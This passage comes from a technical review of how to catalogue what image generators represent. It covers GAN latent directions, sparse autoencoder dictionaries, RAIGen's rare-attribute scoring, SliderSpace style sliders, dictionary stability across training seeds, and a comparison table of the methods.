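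The latent vectors of GANs are much easier to edit and sample from than the dictionaries, but they usually have only a few hundred entries, too few to reserve one for every rare property. Rare properties end up spread over combinations of entries, which may be one reason SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features has room for rare properties, but training may still miss them.

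Later work improved the reconstructions. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) left less than 10% of the variance unexplained, with about a fifth of the features active, and identified over 120 named concepts. All of these dictionaries describe the vector that goes into the generator, so even a complete one would leave out whatever the denoising network itself computes.

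### Looking for rare attributes

Researchers who look at typical images will mostly find features for typical things. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, searched instead for attributes that a model represents but seldom draws. Their method takes one prompt at a time, such as "a photo of a doctor":

1. Generate many images from the prompt and record the activations, at the bottleneck if the model is a U-Net.
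2. Train a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct each activation first from a few broad features and then from progressively more. Keep only the broadest set.
3. Give each feature a minority score and rank the features by it.
4. Drop features that are too similar to a higher-ranked one, and have a vision-language model name the rest from their top images.

The score combines how rarely a feature is active with how unusual its images are:

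minority score = d · (1 − ν)

Here ν is the share of images in which the feature is active. To find d, the method averages the CLIP vectors of the images, giving more weight to those where the feature is strongly active, and measures how far this average is from the average for all the images. It then rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1. If ν is 0.1 and d is 0.8, the score is 0.72. An equally distinctive feature with a ν of 0.9 scores 0.08. A rare feature with a d of 0.1 may just be noise, and it scores 0.09.

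For doctors in SDXL, the highest-ranked features included women, framed portraits, and a medical chart in the background. Sreelatha and colleagues used two vision-language models to check how often the attributes appeared. The attributes appeared in 19% to 22% of images on average in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, while those found by OpenBias, an earlier method that looks for what a model overproduces, appeared in 93% to 94%. In a separate test, 25 people looked at sets of ten images for five professions. On average, they saw each attribute in 0.7 of the ten images for chief executives, the lowest figure, and 2.6 for sheriffs, the highest.

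This is good evidence that a list based on what usually appears in the images would leave out things the model represents and people can name. But the method only ranks features that the SAE has already learned, so it can't find a concept missing from the dictionary. An attribute that appears in a fifth of the images is also not very rare, so the results are weak evidence about concepts that appear in one image in a thousand. Sreelatha and colleagues found that more of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret in FLUX. They also point out that the method can't find groups or attributes that the model never learned.

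### Testing directions against known artists

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, started from the variety of a model's images rather than from its activations. For a single prompt, they generated about 5,000 images with a four-step version of SDXL and converted each to a CLIP vector. They ran principal component analysis on these vectors, then trained one slider, a small change to the model's weights, for each component. The loss for slider i is

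loss = 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the component and Δφᵢ is the change in the image's CLIP vector when the slider is on. Since the components are at right angles, each slider should change the picture in a different way.

Gandikota and colleagues tested this on artistic styles because people had already searched by hand for artists whose style SDXL could imitate and compiled an unusually long list of 4,388. They trained 64 sliders for the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and generated images with three random sliders switched on at a time. They then used FID to compare these images with ones made from the 4,388 artists' names.

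The slider images were closer to the artists' images than those made from a generic prompt, from style names suggested by language models, or with 64 sliders that researchers had defined in advance using the older Concept Sliders method. Ten of the new sliders did as well as those 64. When people compared sets of nine images, they judged the slider images more diverse than those made from the artists' names about half the time (54%).

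FID compares the two collections as a whole, so it doesn't measure how many of the 4,388 styles the sliders reproduce. The collections could have similar colours, textures and subjects overall even if many artists had no match. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may not correspond to particular artists.

SDXL may have more than 40 kinds of artistic variation, even though the scores improved little beyond about 40 directions. Principal component analysis puts small differences last, as it did in GANSpace, and the method can't separate styles that CLIP treats as the same. The number of directions also depends on the prompt. The 50th component for "person" varied about as much as the 20th for "waterfalls".

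Another experiment showed that a model's ordinary images can understate the variety it is able to draw. The four-step model makes less varied pictures than the original SDXL, with an FID of 15.52 compared with 11.72 on a standard set of captions. Using a general set of 64 sliders lowered its FID to 12.12. The model could therefore still produce much of the lost variety with small changes to its weights, although training the sliders may have added some of it.

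### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

If a dictionary listed everything a model represents, training another SAE on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs, the usual choice for image generators, were less consistent than L1 SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

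Agreement was higher in an experiment in the survey by Shi and colleagues, which compared two much smaller dictionaries of 3,072 features each. For 94% of the features in one dictionary, the other had a feature with a similar direction, meaning a cosine of at least 0.7. The result depends on the size of the dictionary and on how close two directions must be to count as a match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The features that reappeared contributed most of the reconstruction of activations. The unstable ones were mostly rare and had little effect individually, but together they covered the same few dimensions in every run, so they weren't just noise.

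For example, one SAE might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might use (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Either pair can describe any point in the plane if we allow negative coefficients. But no direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction in the other, so comparing the features one by one makes the dictionaries look quite different, even though they contain the same information. Combining the dictionaries from several runs would give a longer list without adding anything the first one lacked.

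These results all come from language models. The closest test on images is in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which used DINOv2, a network that analyses pictures but doesn't generate them. Over four runs with different seeds, TopK SAEs scored only about 0.5 for stability, where 1 means identical dictionaries. The paper proposes a more stable design, but according to work that Shi and colleagues discuss, the added stability came from giving every run the same starting point and disappeared when the starting points were independent.

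No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on a diffusion model. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 dictionaries only once, so their survey can't show how much the features would change if a dictionary were retrained. If diffusion models are like language models in this respect, features for rare concepts may be the least likely to reappear, and their absence is also the hardest to detect from explained variance.

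### Comparing the methods

The table compares five ways of listing what an image generator represents. Where nobody has reported a measure of completeness, the table gives the nearest available result.

| Method | Labels needed | Size of the list | Completeness measure reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN units | Object classes from a segmentation network | 512 units in one layer | None | People agreed on a description for 201 of 512 living-room units |
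| StyleSpace channels | Scores from face classifiers | 9,088 channels | DCI completeness, and coverage of a list of attributes | DCI of 0.87 and 0.81 in two comparisons; at least one channel for 16 of 26 attributes |
| h-space directions | Captions or labelled faces for some methods, none for others | As many as the researcher looks for | None | Only tests of individual edits |
| Attention maps | A list of words | As long as the user's list | None | 71.0% overlap (mIoU) with outlined objects for ConceptAttention |
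| SAE dictionaries | None for training, but people or models must name the features | 5,120 per block in SDXL Turbo, 18,432 per layer in the survey of 150 | Explained variance | 67% to 79% in SDXL Turbo with 20 features kept; 0.75 to 0.9997 in the survey |

We can't rank the methods from these results, because no common test exists and each number measures something different. The models also differ, since StyleSpace exists only in StyleGAN-type generators and h-space only in diffusion models with a U-Net.

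A fair comparison of h-space directions, single neurons and SAE features would need to test all three in the same U-Net, using the same long list of concepts, including rare ones. For each method, researchers could count how many concepts have a matching feature, and then how many they can change without altering the rest of the image. Attention maps would have an unfair advantage in the first count because the user supplies the words.

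StyleSpace's 16 of 26 attributes is the only result in the table that measures coverage. It comes from a GAN that generates only faces, and the researchers chose the attributes themselves.
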